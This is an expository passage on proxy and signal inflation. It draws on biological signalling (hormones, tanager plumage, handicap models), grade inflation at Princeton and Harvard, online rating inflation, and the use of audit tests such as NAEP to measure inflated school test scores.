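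CG may have carried real information after the initial forgery. To make the hormone, an embryo has to build a protein and attach sugars to it, so a high level suggests that basic cell functions are working. Extra gene copies would have weakened that link while only some embryos had them. Once every embryo had the same number, the copies no longer gave any embryo an advantage, and differences in CG could again reflect differences in health. McCoy and Haig leave open whether tests like this stay useful by screening out the worst candidates or by distinguishing among the best, but even a heavily inflated hormone could screen out the worst.

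### How tanager feathers amplify pigment

To find out how real feathers enhance colour, McCoy, Shultz and colleagues (2021), in *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers*, examined museum specimens of one male and one female from each of ten kinds of *Ramphocelus* tanager. In these tropical American songbirds, males have much more vivid colours than females.

The estimated ratio of female to male carotenoids was 0.95, too close to equal for pigment to explain the difference in colour. But male feathers tended to have wider, more oblong barbs, the branches that grow from the central shaft. Simulations of light passing through idealized barbs suggested that the male shape sends more light through the pigmented part, about 74% more for red light at the centre of the barb, which makes the colour richer without extra pigment. Among males, those with wider, more oblong barbs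 also had more saturated colours.

Barb shape explained only part of the colour difference between the sexes. Some females also had melanin, a dark pigment, in their colourful feathers. When the researchers modelled three brightly coloured species, removing the melanin's effect and adding the male barb shape made the female's colour closely match the male's in two species but not in the third.

These results make it hard to treat the males' colour as a simple readout of their pigment, but they don't show that females have been misled. The study compares males with females, whereas a female choosing a mate compares males with each other. If all the males of a species have similar barbs, the shape makes them all look redder without changing their ranking by pigment. To estimate *v*, researchers would have to measure many males of one species, along with their health. McCoy and colleagues call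 their analysis exploratory and say more work is needed to find out whether any of these structures depend on a male's quality.

Guppies may be an intermediate case. Males have orange spots coloured by carotenoids from their food, but they add a similar red pigment that they make themselves. The guppy researchers cited by McCoy and colleagues think this reduces the spots' value as an indicator without eliminating it.

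### The dispute over costly signals

McCoy and Haig's view that honest signalling never reaches a stable state conflicts with a long tradition in biology. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that displays such as the peacock's tail are reliable because they are a burden to the animal, an idea that became known as the handicap principle. In 1990, Alan Grafen published a model in which exaggerated signals can stay honest indefinitely, as long as extra display harms a weak male more than a strong one.

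*A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) extended this model to traits that already reflected quality before they became signals. A bird's tail, for example, has a best length for flying, which the paper assumes is greater for better males. When females start to prefer longer tails, every male above the lowest quality grows one somewhat too long for flight, because a small departure from the best length does very little harm. His tail stops at the length where the gain in attractiveness no longer outweighs the harm from flying worse.

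The amount of exaggeration depends on how steeply the best length for flight rises with quality. If that slope is β, and units are chosen so that the strength of female preference and the tolerance for a badly sized tail are both 1, the excess length approaches 1/β as quality increases. With a slope of 2, the best males end up about half a unit past their ideal length, and with a slope of 0.5, about two units past it. When the slope is shallow, a weak male's natural tail is nearly as long as a strong male's, so a weak male needs little extra length to imitate a strong one, and strong males must exceed their ideal length by more to stand out.

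In both cases, the tails are longer than they would be without the preference, but tail length still rises with quality, and females can infer each male's quality exactly.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, accept the logic of Grafen's model but deny that it supports Zahavi. In their view, the model describes males making an efficient trade-off between mating and survival, and waste does not keep them honest. They point to later theory showing that a loss of fitness among honest signallers is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. The fitness a weak male would lose by bluffing can keep him from trying. Biernaskie and colleagues get a compatible result in which honest males lose almost no fitness when β is very large. The size of a display is therefore a poor guide to how much information it carries.

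*The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (2022) similarly treats sexual displays as investments that males balance against survival. It predicts that honesty can break down only if returns on investment in survival accelerate, with each unit bringing more than the last. This result assumes that a male's fitness is the product of his mating success and survival rather than their sum.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the models hold fixed. In the model by Biernaskie and colleagues, males differ only in quality, so two equally good males have equally long tails. Frankel and Kartik's agents also differ in gaming ability, and this second difference makes the signal harder to interpret. The tail model also keeps the burden of exaggeration fixed over time. It may therefore leave out changes such as extra gene copies and wider feather barbs, which can give an agent more signal for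 the same burden.

Biologists call a signal with a physical link to quality an index signal. Such signals are supposed to avoid inflation, and John and colleagues suggest that some may be impossible to inflate. Yet many biologists regard carotenoid colour as an index of metabolism, and McCoy and Haig say CG could in theory have served as an index of an embryo's ability to make proteins. The evaluator doesn't observe either process directly. A female sees colour, which depends on feather shape as well as pigment, and a mother's body responds to the level of CG, which depends on how long the molecule lasts as well as how fast the embryo makes it.

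### Three rates of change

*The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals* (2024), a commentary published with the paper by John and colleagues, offers an explanation for why these models reach opposite conclusions. It compares three rates: how fast evaluators change their preference for a signal, how fast agents increase their investment in it, and how fast its marginal cost falls. Marginal cost is the added burden of producing a little more signal, such as the extra danger from a slightly longer tail.

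Preference for a signal encourages agents to invest in it, and marginal cost limits how much they invest. The older models treat that limit as permanent. In the commentary's framework, the pressure to invest more also favours ways of producing the signal at lower cost, so the limit can rise.

| Order of the rates | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Preferences change much faster than investment, and investment grows much faster than costs fall | Costly signals can stay stable, and evaluators can ignore inflated ones |
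| Costs fall faster than investment grows | Even costly signals eventually inflate, unless investment itself grows very slowly |
| Preferences change slowly compared with investment | Inflated signals persist, and the treadmill turns more slowly |

The first row describes the handicap principle and similar models. Even in these models, a treadmill can start if evaluators misperceive the signal. The second row is closest to McCoy and Haig's account. If they are right, CG probably belongs there, because a longer-lasting molecule takes fewer resources to maintain at any given level.

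In the third row, inflated signals last because evaluators are slow to abandon them. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a preference for a partly reliable signal can be stable. An evaluator whose proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with quality may do better by keeping it than by choosing at random.

The framework also separates two explanations for why an index signal resists inflation. Producing more of the signal may always be costly, or its level may be physically fixed, so that no amount of investment would change it. To establish the second explanation, a researcher would have to show that the limit on the signal is unrelated to the cost of producing it.

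So far this sorts models by their assumptions, but it doesn't establish how much faster one rate must be than another before a stable signal starts to inflate. Someone could work that out by extending an existing model of signal inflation so that signals become easier to produce over time.

### What counts as failure in nature

Another commentary in the same issue disputes two of the biological examples that John and colleagues use. One is runaway sexual selection, in which peacocks' tails and peahens' preference for large tails keep growing together, even if the tails make males less healthy. The commentary argues that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible. If other peahens prefer large tails, a healthy son with a small tail will find few mates, so a male's large tail is an accurate sign that his sons will attract mates.

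John and colleagues partly answer this objection in their original paper. They hold that a claim of proxy failure always refers to a particular evaluator's goal at a particular level, so the same tail can be a good proxy for grandchildren and a bad one for health. Pernu (2024) argues more broadly, in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how wide a view the observer takes. The objection therefore seems right about the peahen if her goal is grandchildren, but it does not undermine the treadmill in general, which John and colleagues say requires only a conflict of interest between low-quality males and choosy females.

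The other disputed example is the race among newborn marsupials. Northern quolls have eight teats but may give birth to as many as 17 young, and in one case that McCoy and Haig cite, all the losers had disappeared within 12 hours. John and colleagues suggest that newborns may put so much into the race that the winners are less healthy later. The critic replies that winning a teat makes no evolutionary sense if the winner then dies before reproducing. Selection should favor the best balance between winning and surviving, which is also in the mother's interest.

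This reply seems incomplete, because a newborn can gain by taking a teat from a healthier sibling. Imagine 16 newborns competing for eight teats, each with a 50% chance of getting one and an 80% chance of surviving if it does. One of them has stronger forelimbs, which raise its chance of getting a teat to 90% but lower its chance of surviving with one to 70%. Its overall chance of surviving rises from 40% to 63%, while on average 0.32 fewer of its siblings survive. Full siblings share half their genes, but even if half of that loss counts against the newborn, selection still favors the trait. Once every newborn has it, the chance of getting a teat is back to 50%, and the mother raises 5.6 young on average instead of 6.4.

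So the conflict is possible in principle, but McCoy and Haig had only asked whether it occurs in real marsupials.

The critic proposes warning colours as a better example. Many poisonous animals have bright markings, and many harmless species mimic them, yet predators generally keep avoiding both because eating a poisonous animal harms them far more than missing a harmless meal. Suppose only one in five brightly marked insects is poisonous, and a predator gains 1 from eating a harmless insect and loses 10 from eating a poisonous one. It then loses 1.2 on average for each brightly marked insect it eats, and it does better to avoid them all until fewer than one in eleven is poisonous.

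## Why one evaluator cannot stop inflation alone: grades and online ratings

An evaluator may know that a proxy is inflated and still be unable to drop it, because other evaluators keep judging its agents by that proxy. A peahen's sons have to attract other peahens, and a university's graduates have to impress employers who also read transcripts from other universities. An evaluator that tightens or abandons the proxy alone makes its own agents look worse.

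### Fisher's argument about mate choice

McCoy and Haig credit the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher with recognizing this obstacle in mate choice. In an invented example, a red male's son has a 50% chance of surviving to breed, and a plain male's son has a 60% chance. Most females insist on red, so a surviving red son finds 1.2 mates on average and a surviving plain son only 0.4. A female who picks a plain male gets a healthier son, but he can expect 0.24 mates (0.6 × 0.4), against 0.6 for a red son (0.5 × 1.2). If every female ignored colour, and survivors of both kinds found one mate on average, the plain son would do better, with 0.6 expected mates against 0.5.

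As John and colleagues point out, the evaluator in mate choice is the whole population of potential mates, so no single body can change the standard. The females would have to change it together, and they have no way to agree to do so.

Fisher's argument also helps explain the runaway growth of displays such as peacocks' tails. A choosy female's sons tend to inherit their father's ornament and her daughters her taste, so the ornament and the preference for it spread together. McCoy and Haig call a display that outlives its usefulness as a signal "aesthetic residue".

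### What strict grading does to students

For universities, the size of the penalty depends on whether the people who read transcripts know how strictly each university grades. Two universities might have equally good students, but the strict one gives A's to its top 20% and the lenient one to its top 60%, with B's for everyone else. An employer uses the grade to estimate where each applicant ranks in ability, from 0 to 100.

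| Student's true rank | Grade: strict / lenient | Estimate if the employer knows both policies: strict / lenient | Estimate if the employer treats all A's alike: strict / lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | A / A | 90 / 70 | 75 / 75 |
| 40–80 | B / A | 40 / 70 | 33 / 75 |
| 0–40 | B / B | 40 / 20 | 33 / 33 |
| Average of all students | | 50 / 50 | 42 / 58 |

An employer who treats all A's alike underrates the strict university's students by 8 points on average. An employer who knows both policies gets the averages right, but students ranked between 40 and 80 still lose 30 points under strict grading because they no longer share a grade with the best. Everyone else gains 20. A university that tightens its grading can therefore expect opposition from many students even if employers adjust perfectly.

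### Princeton's experiment

In April 2004, Princeton's faculty adopted a policy recommending that each department give A-range grades (A+, A or A−) for no more than 35% of course work and 55% of junior and senior independent work. *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment* (Eisgruber, 2013) quotes the policy's two aims, which were that students in different departments should face the same standards and that students should be able to tell from their grades the difference between their ordinarily good work and their best.

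Princeton (2006) reported that A-range grades fell from 47.0% of course grades in the two years before the policy to 41.0% in the first two years under it. The gap between the humanities, which gave the most A's, and the natural sciences, which gave the fewest, shrank from about 20 percentage points to about 11.

The share never fell to the target, however. It was 41.8% in 2010–13 and had been rising since 2009 as monitoring became more lax, according to *About-Face on Grading?* (Wasley, 2016). Princeton had hoped that other elite universities would follow, but no other Ivy League university did. Wellesley College, outside the league, set guidelines in 2004 that average grades in its 100- and 200-level courses should not exceed a B+. A study that Wasley cites found that Wellesley's grades came down, but racial gaps in grading widened and the departments most affected lost enrolments. The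 researchers warned other institutions about the risks of "unilateral disarmament".

Princeton found little sign that employers or graduate schools penalized its students. The share of seniors with a full-time job by May rose from 29.4% in the class of 2004 to 35.0% in the class of 2006, and the share of medical school applicants who got in rose from 88.5% to 95.0%. These figures are weak evidence, because the economy affects them too and the class of 2006 had earned only two years of grades under the policy. But a faculty committee that reviewed the whole decade also found no measurable harm to most students' prospects.

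The committee found one exception, students in the ROTC, which trains military officers. The military ranks them by grade point average (GPA) when it assigns their first posts, so lower grades put them at a disadvantage. This matches the prediction in the table for an evaluator that treats all grades alike.

Jay Granzow, a surgery professor at UCLA, disputed the committee's conclusion in a letter responding to Wasley's article. In his experience, people who read hundreds of applications don't adjust for how strictly a university grades, and a 3.7 looks better than a 3.3. A small disadvantage like this could easily go unnoticed in annual placement figures.

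The policy did clearer damage to recruitment and campus life. The committee was surprised to learn that students at Harvard, Stanford and Yale were using it to recruit against Princeton. Coaches said it made athletes harder to attract, and the dean of admission said it was the most discussed topic at events for prospective students. Current students treated the targets as quotas and felt they were competing for a limited supply of A's. The committee thought the best reasons for a change had more to do with psychology and campus atmosphere than with students' prospects (Princeton, 2014).

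Princeton's faculty removed the targets on October 6, 2014. Eisgruber, the university's president, told Wasley that "being out there alone increased the stress around our policy". Acting alone seems to have hurt Princeton mainly with applicants, who could choose a university with easier grades, and less with employers.

The committee doubted that the targets had done much, because the steepest drop in grades came before the policy took effect. It concluded that talking about grading might work just as well. But professors may have graded more strictly because they knew the policy was coming, and talking did not hold grades down for long after the targets were removed. The Daily Princetonian (2026) reported that 66.7% of grades were in the A range in 2024–25, up from 47.9% in 2002–03. In *A’s Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026), Clarence Rowley, who had chaired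 the committee, said it may have been "overly optimistic" to leave the matter to departments.

### Harvard's cap on A's

At Harvard, flat A's made up 24% of grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a review by the dean of undergraduate education. The grade point average needed for the highest honours had reached 3.989 out of 4.

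According to Claybaugh, Harvard instructors compete for students because high enrolments guarantee teaching work for graduate students and can bring a department new posts. An instructor who grades harder than colleagues risks losing students. About half of the faculty surveyed said they could not award the grades students had earned.

Instructors also worry about student evaluations, which became compulsory in 2008 and can affect careers. An analysis for the review found that grades only weakly predicted evaluation scores, which suggests that these fears were exaggerated. But the review urged instructors to grade more strictly, and the share of flat A's fell to 53% that autumn. According to Claybaugh, as reported in Harvard Magazine's *Faculty Postpone Vote on Grade Inflation Reforms*, evaluation scores then dropped sharply for the instructors who had graded harder. Students may punish an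 instructor who suddenly becomes strict, even if grades predict little when nearly everyone grades generously.

A faculty subcommittee concluded that appeals to individual instructors would not work for long, because they put the first to comply at a disadvantage. Harvard's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) therefore recommended a binding limit. In a course with *N* undergraduates taking it for a letter grade, the instructor may award at most

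0.2N + 4

flat A's. There is no limit on A− or any lower grade.

| Students in the course | Maximum number of A's | Maximum share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

The extra four A's are meant for small courses, which often attract advanced and motivated students. With them, A's would probably make up about 34% of all grades. Instructors can opt out of the cap only by grading the whole course as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The subcommittee feared that if instructors could opt out and keep letter grades, students would seek out uncapped courses and uncapped grading would become normal again.

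The proposal also replaces GPA with average percentile rank for honours and prizes. In a course of *n* students, the student in position *r*, counting from the bottom, gets (r − 1)/(n − 1), and students with the same grade share the average of their positions. In a course of 100 where 20 students get an A and everyone else an A−, an A− puts a student at about the 40th percentile. If 70 get an A, an A− puts a student at only about the 15th. Generous grading cannot raise everyone's rank, since the average rank in any course is 50%.

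Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports that in May 2026 the faculty approved the cap by 458 votes to 201 and the new ranking by 498 to 157. They rejected a "satisfactory-plus" grade for courses that opt out. The changes take effect in autumn 2027, and Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that the faculty will receive a review after three years. In a student survey that February, 85% of respondents had opposed the cap.

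The cap should largely end the competition among Harvard's instructors to give more A's. They can still compete by giving more A−'s, so the bottom of the scale may stay as compressed as before. Departments could also give more A's by splitting large courses into smaller ones, since the cap allows 40 A's across five courses of 20 students but only 24 in one course of 100. The subcommittee expects the new ranking to discourage students from crowding into small courses, where an A− can put them at a low percentile.

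Harvard is still acting without other universities, as Princeton did, and its policy will cap each course. Claybaugh's review describes Princeton's policy as the same kind of cap, but it was a recommendation to whole departments. Rowley says that many people made the same mistake, and that Princeton students' stress came mainly from believing in such a cap.

Harvard has tried harder to get outsiders to adjust. It plans to explain the cap on transcripts, and it consulted admissions deans at the law and medical schools where its students most often apply. The deans all said the cap would make grades more useful, and they were confident it would not make applicants less attractive. One law school dean called current grades "almost useless", and the deans said they were relying on admission tests more than they would like. Employers set a minimum GPA for only 3.0% of the jobs they advertised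 at Harvard.

This suggests that the penalty for strict grading may be small, but the deans were predicting their own behaviour. Princeton's experience gives more reason to worry about applicants than about admissions offices. Several deans expected other universities to follow Harvard, but Princeton had no plans to change its policy when Cipriano reported on it in March 2026, two months before the vote.

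### One standard for a whole country

England's school exams avoid much of this problem because one regulator, Ofqual, oversees standards for all the exam boards. Grades rose during the pandemic, when teachers' assessments replaced cancelled exams, and in 2023 Ofqual returned to roughly the pre-pandemic standard. The stricter grading applied to everyone taking the exams that summer, so no school put its pupils at a disadvantage against other schools by accepting it. Pupils were still at a disadvantage compared with those graded during the pandemic, because an employer who sees a B from 2023 and an A from 2021 may not know that the two can reflect equally good work.

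English universities, by contrast, award their own degrees. Their regulator, the Office for Students, estimates how much of the growth in first-class degrees cannot be explained by changes in the students themselves. Suppose 15% of students got a first in some early year. A statistical model uses later students' school grades, subjects and backgrounds to predict that 18% of them will get one, but 30% do. The other 12 percentage points of the increase are "unexplained".

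The 12 unexplained points could reflect lower standards, but they could also reflect better teaching or harder work. The 3 explained points may not reflect real improvement either. The model uses school grades to measure how good students are, so if those grades have inflated, it will overstate how much students have improved.

### Ratings that nobody wants to lower

On an online marketplace, each customer is a separate evaluator, and ratings can inflate just because customers don't want to hurt anyone. Suppose a third of buyers think a typical seller deserves three stars, a third think four and a third think five. If everyone is honest, the average is 4. But if no buyer wants to leave a rating below the average, because the seller could lose work, buyers who would have given three stars now give four, and the average rises to 4.33. Four stars is now below average too, so those buyers switch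 to five, and every seller ends up with a perfect score.

Sellers in this example did nothing to raise their scores. Each lenient rating made an honest one more harmful to the seller who received it, which gave the next buyer another reason to be lenient. A buyer who goes back to giving honest ratings hurts a few sellers and barely changes the average.

Filippas, Horton and Golden describe this mechanism in *Reputation Inflation*, a study of an online labour marketplace. They attribute a rise in public ratings over time to raters' reluctance to harm the workers they rate. They compared these ratings with written reviews and with private feedback, which did less harm because future clients could not see it. If public ratings had risen only because workers improved, private feedback and reviews should have improved as much, but they did not.

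Harvard instructors have more selfish reasons to be lenient, but kindness also plays a part. Claybaugh says the College spent about a decade reminding them how many students were struggling, and that many instructors responded by relaxing requirements and raising grades. As A's became normal, lower grades became more harmful, and one student said, "We are terrified of the A-."

### Did the students get better?

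Higher grades could also mean better work. The Harvard Crimson (2025) noted that Harvard's 2023 report on grading had allowed for this possibility, while the 2025 review called grades inflated outright. *Princeton likely to rescind grade deflation policy* (2014), a post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, criticized commentators for assuming that students were no better than in the past.

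Some evidence supports the more favourable explanation. Harvard students reported spending 6.30 hours a week outside class on each course in spring 2025, up from 5.55 in spring 2015. Smita Brunnermeier, who teaches economics at Princeton, told Cipriano that rising grades in her department accurately reflect exam performance and better theses. She doesn't think students have become smarter, but says they have far more resources to help them produce excellent work.

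However, hours measure effort rather than learning, and students reported their own hours. Humanities professors at Harvard say they have cut reading lists and replaced novels with short stories because students struggle with texts that earlier students managed easily. An A in an easier course may reflect less learning even if the student worked just as hard.

The speed of some changes also suggests that graders were responsible. Harvard's share of A's fell by about 7 percentage points within months of the dean's appeal, and students' work is unlikely to have got that much worse over a summer. Grades had also spiked in the year of remote teaching. These changes show that standards can move quickly, but not how much of the slower rise since 2005 came from leniency.

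The Harvard subcommittee argues that even if students have really improved, they should not get more A's. Harvard reserves the grade for "extraordinary distinction", so if everyone improves, the bar for an A should rise. This is a good argument for limiting A's, but it does not show whether students have learned more.

To find out, a university could take old and new exam scripts from similar courses whose content had changed little, remove the names and dates, and ask professors to mark them all to one standard. Suppose the professors used the standard of 2005, when 24% of grades were A's, and gave A's to 35% of the work from 2025. About 11 points of the 36-point rise to 60% would then reflect better work, and the other 25 would reflect more lenient grading. Supervised exams would be best, since a better essay written at home may owe more to AI software than to learning.

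For sellers, the equivalent is information that a customer has no reason to soften, such as whether a client hires the same worker again. If public ratings rise while the rehiring rate for similar jobs stays flat, leniency is the more likely explanation, but if both rise, the workers may have improved.

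## Measuring score inflation with a second test: evidence from schools

Old exam scripts and rehiring rates can both serve as *audit measures*, which are second measures of the same goal that agents had little reason or chance to optimise. For a school test, the obvious audit measure is another test of the same subject that nobody prepares for. If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should do better on both tests, but if teachers have mainly become better at preparing them for one test, most of the gain should not appear on the other.

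A simple formula gives the share of the gain that is missing:

unmatched share = (gain on the high-stakes test − gain on the audit test) ÷ gain on the high-stakes test

The two tests use different scales, so researchers first convert each gain into standard deviations of pupils' scores. Suppose a state rewards schools for their scores on a mathematics test. The average score rises by 0.4 standard deviations, while the average on an audit test rises by 0.1. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil now scores at what used to be the 66th percentile on the state's test, but only the 54th on the audit test. The share of the gain on the state's test that is not matched on the audit test is (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ 0.4, or 75%.

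American researchers often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. A sample of pupils in each state takes it, usually every two years, and little depends on the results. AI researchers apply the same idea when they write new versions of old benchmarks.

### Other reasons for a gap

The unmatched share equals score inflation only if both tests would have shown the same gain without any teaching to the test. That assumption can be false if the tests differ in content. Suppose fractions make up half of the state's test and an eighth of the audit test, and pupils improve only at fractions. Good teaching would then produce a gain roughly four times as large on the state's test, which matches the gains of 0.4 and 0.1.

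Motivation is less of a problem, as long as it stays the same from year to year. Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, which might lower their audit scores by 0.2 standard deviations. If this happens in both years, the audit gain is still 0.1. Low effort is a bigger problem when researchers compare two tests at one point in time, because the gap it creates looks like inflation on the test that counts.

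Usually only a sample of pupils takes an audit test, so the measured gain is uncertain. If the average in each year has a standard error of 0.05, the gain of 0.1 has a margin of error of about 0.14. The unmatched share could then be from about 40% to 110%. Schools can also distort the comparison by keeping weak pupils away from one of the tests.

Converting gains to standard deviations does not make two tests fully comparable, because random error spreads scores out and makes the same amount of learning look smaller on the less reliable test. If random error accounts for 19% of the variance in scores, a true gain of 0.4 standard deviations shows up as 0.36.

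An audit can also miss inflation. When both tests are multiple-choice, a trick for eliminating wrong answers raises scores on both, so even the part of a gain that appears on both tests may not reflect better knowledge of the subject.

### A district that went back to its old test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large, high-poverty American school district that used one commercial multiple-choice test (Test C) until the spring of 1986 and a similar one (Test B) from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Lorrie Shepard, one of the researchers, later argued in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that independent confirmation of this kind is more compelling for policymakers who think teachers are resisting accountability.

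The scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, which was the national midpoint for third-graders tested in spring.

| Median school's score | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The district's own mathematics scores follow a pattern known as the *sawtooth*. Scores drop when a new test replaces the old one, then climb back as teachers and pupils get used to the new one. The district's median fell by about half a school year when the test changed and had fully recovered by 1990.

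The drop is an imprecise measure of inflation on the old test. Pupils were less familiar with Test B. Its norms, the national results that define an average score, were also seven years newer than Test C's and harder, so the same performance earned a lower grade equivalent. The climb is ambiguous too, since pupils may really have been learning more.

Giving Test C again helps settle the matter because the questions and norms were the same as in 1986. Pupils scored about four months lower than their predecessors had. Their recovery on Test B had not carried over to the test the district had stopped using.

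The district also scored higher on Test B than on Test C in 1990. The median school score on Test C was 3.7, exactly average on newer norms comparable with those of Test B. The median on Test B was about six months higher. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. The highest school median on Test B was 8.4, nominally the level of an eighth-grader, although the test's scale stretches high scores. The highest on Test C was 5.1.

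The reading results do not fit this pattern as well. Scores fell by eight months when the test changed and had risen by only one month three years later. In 1990, as in mathematics, pupils did about four months worse on Test C than pupils had in 1986, but the median school did no better on Test B than on Test C. The schools seem to have lost an advantage on the old reading test without gaining much of one on the new test.

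Koretz and colleagues checked other explanations for the gaps. Schools where minority enrolment had grown tended to decline more on Test C, but average enrolment had barely changed, so this could not explain the overall decline. They also gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official test. Pupils did about as well on it, even though the result didn't count. In mathematics, the median was at the 78th percentile both times. In reading it went from the 57th to the 55th, and in vocabulary from the 61st to the 63rd.

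Another group took a new test written to match the content of Test B and the district's curriculum, but with other types of question, including open-ended ones. Because such questions may be harder, the researchers used pupils from two other districts to put the new test on Test B's scale. One district had low-stakes testing, and the other had high-stakes testing but did not use Test B. After this correction, pupils in the original district scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B, a difference of seven months, and 7 points lower in reading, a difference of three months.

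### Cheating or pressure?

Doubts about rising scores had become public a few years earlier. John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, wondered why his state kept scoring above the national average on commercial tests even though it did badly by other measures. In 1987 he reported that elementary school pupils in every state scored above the national average on such tests. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

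Cannell mainly blamed dishonest educators and lax security. A district could buy a test, let teachers read the questions in advance, allow pupils extra time and score the answers itself. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, complains that later researchers ignored this explanation and cited Cannell's data as evidence that high stakes inflate scores.

With one exception, the tests in Cannell's data had no direct consequences set by the state. South Carolina, for instance, had a graduation exam with sealed booklets that teachers were not allowed to see, but its inflated scores came from a commercial test that teachers could read beforehand. Phelps is right that such data cannot show that formal penalties cause inflation. The data also cannot show whether scores on the graduation exam were inflated, because Cannell did not report them.

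Part of this dispute is about what counts as a stake. Phelps says that the commercial tests mattered most to administrators, who could advertise rising scores as evidence of their own performance. That gives them a reason to raise scores even if the law attaches no consequences to them. Pressure and lax security can also work together. In the two-agent contest, publicity or bonuses increase the prize, and an unsealed booklet makes gaming easier.

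Phelps tried to separate the explanations with Cannell's data. He measured each state's inflation by subtracting its lead over the national average on NAEP from its lead over the national midpoint on commercial tests. Wisconsin, for example, was 20.3 points above the midpoint on its commercial tests and 14 points above average on NAEP, so its inflation was 6.3 points.

By this measure, states with lax security averaged 10.6 points of inflation, and states with tight security averaged 8.9. States that changed their test questions regularly averaged 9.3, compared with 10.0 for those that didn't. States with some high-stakes testing averaged 11.4, compared with 8.2 for states with none, but that difference was not statistically significant.

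Phelps then put these factors into a regression covering 20 states. High-stakes testing was associated with about 6.5 points less inflation, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.085). Test security and changing the questions had no detectable effect. Phelps acknowledges that this is a poor test of Cannell's explanation, because a state with several tests may have described the security of one and reported inflated scores from another.

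The strongest predictor of inflation was a low NAEP score. Phelps suggests that administrators in weak states inflated scores to make up for a poor reputation, but his measure would produce some of this pattern by itself. If commercial test scores were unrelated to NAEP scores, his inflation figure would still fall by one point for every extra point on NAEP, because he subtracts the NAEP score. He found a fall of 0.55 points. The regression therefore gives little support to either side.

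He also argues that if high stakes caused inflation, it should be worst in the grades closest to a graduation exam. But scores on the commercial tests fell from the lower grades to the higher ones in 22 states and rose in only two. This is evidence against the idea that one high-stakes exam inflates scores on every other test in a school system, but we can infer little from it about inflation on the high-stakes exam itself.

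Phelps's criticisms of the 1991 study are more serious. The results were preliminary, and the researchers kept the names of the district and the tests secret, so nobody could repeat the study. They described the testing as high-stakes without saying what the stakes were. Phelps adds that pupils try harder on tests that count, and that there is no reason to expect equal scores on two tests with different content, especially when the curriculum may have changed between 1986 and 1990.

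The results on the parallel form are fairly good evidence against the explanations based on cheating and effort. Pupils should have done worse on a fresh form given by outsiders if teachers had drilled leaked questions or altered answer sheets, or if the pupils were no longer trying. Taking a similar test a few weeks before may have helped them, but to hide these effects it would have had to cancel them out almost exactly in all three subjects.

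Phelps finds this result suspicious, since a test with real stakes should have motivated pupils to do better. But the stakes may have been for schools and teachers, in which case third-graders had no special reason to try harder on the official test. The study doesn't give enough detail to check this.

The objection about content is harder to dismiss, at least for the comparison between Tests B and C. The specially written test is better evidence because it covered the same content as Test B. In mathematics, pupils in this district did worse on it than pupils elsewhere with the same Test B score. Teaching aimed narrowly at Test B would have this effect. Cheating on the official test would not explain why pupils also did well on the parallel form. But this evidence comes from one grade in one district, so we can't tell from it how common such inflation was.

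In a federal programme for disadvantaged pupils, schools that tested in autumn and again in spring reported larger gains than schools that tested a full year apart. Researchers listed teaching to the test among several possible reasons. Phelps points out that only the full-year gains are reduced by what pupils forget over the summer, which is about 0.1 standard deviations according to a review he cites. An audit can mislead in the same way if its two tests cover different months.

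### State tests and NAEP since 2009

In a more recent study covering far more schools, *Two Watches*, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared changes on state tests with changes on NAEP in reading and mathematics for grades 4 and 8. They used only periods in which a state had kept its test and pass marks comparable. To look for changes they might have missed, they rechecked the documents for cases with unusually large gaps, mixed with ordinary cases so that they couldn't tell which were which.

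Over two years, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores. Reardon and colleagues cite Ho's study of 26 states in 2003–05 and Jacob's study of four states in the 1990s, which both found a gap of 0.08.

| Period | Number of comparisons | Change on state tests | Change on NAEP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | 133 | +0.094 | +0.026 | 0.068 |
| 2011–13 | 142 | +0.043 | +0.033 | 0.009 |
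| 2013–15 | 26 | +0.053 | −0.033 | 0.086 |
| 2015–17 | 105 | +0.023 | −0.013 | 0.036 |
| 2017–19 | 93 | +0.019 | −0.035 | 0.055 |
| 2019–22 | 122 | −0.162 | −0.143 | −0.019 |
| 2022–24 | 129 | +0.044 | −0.006 | 0.049 |

The state column is the NAEP average for all states plus the gap found in the comparable cases. Some gaps differ slightly from those implied by the other columns because of rounding. The overall figure of 0.05 leaves out 2019–22, which spans three years and includes the pandemic.

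The unmatched share is not much use here because it becomes unstable when the gain it divides by is small. It is 72% in 2009–11 and 21% in 2011–13, and it exceeds 100% whenever state scores rise while NAEP scores fall. The gap itself is easier to interpret. If a state's gap stayed at 0.05 standard deviations for five two-year periods in a row, the state's test would show 0.25 standard deviations more progress than NAEP. Many states change tests too often for a record that long.

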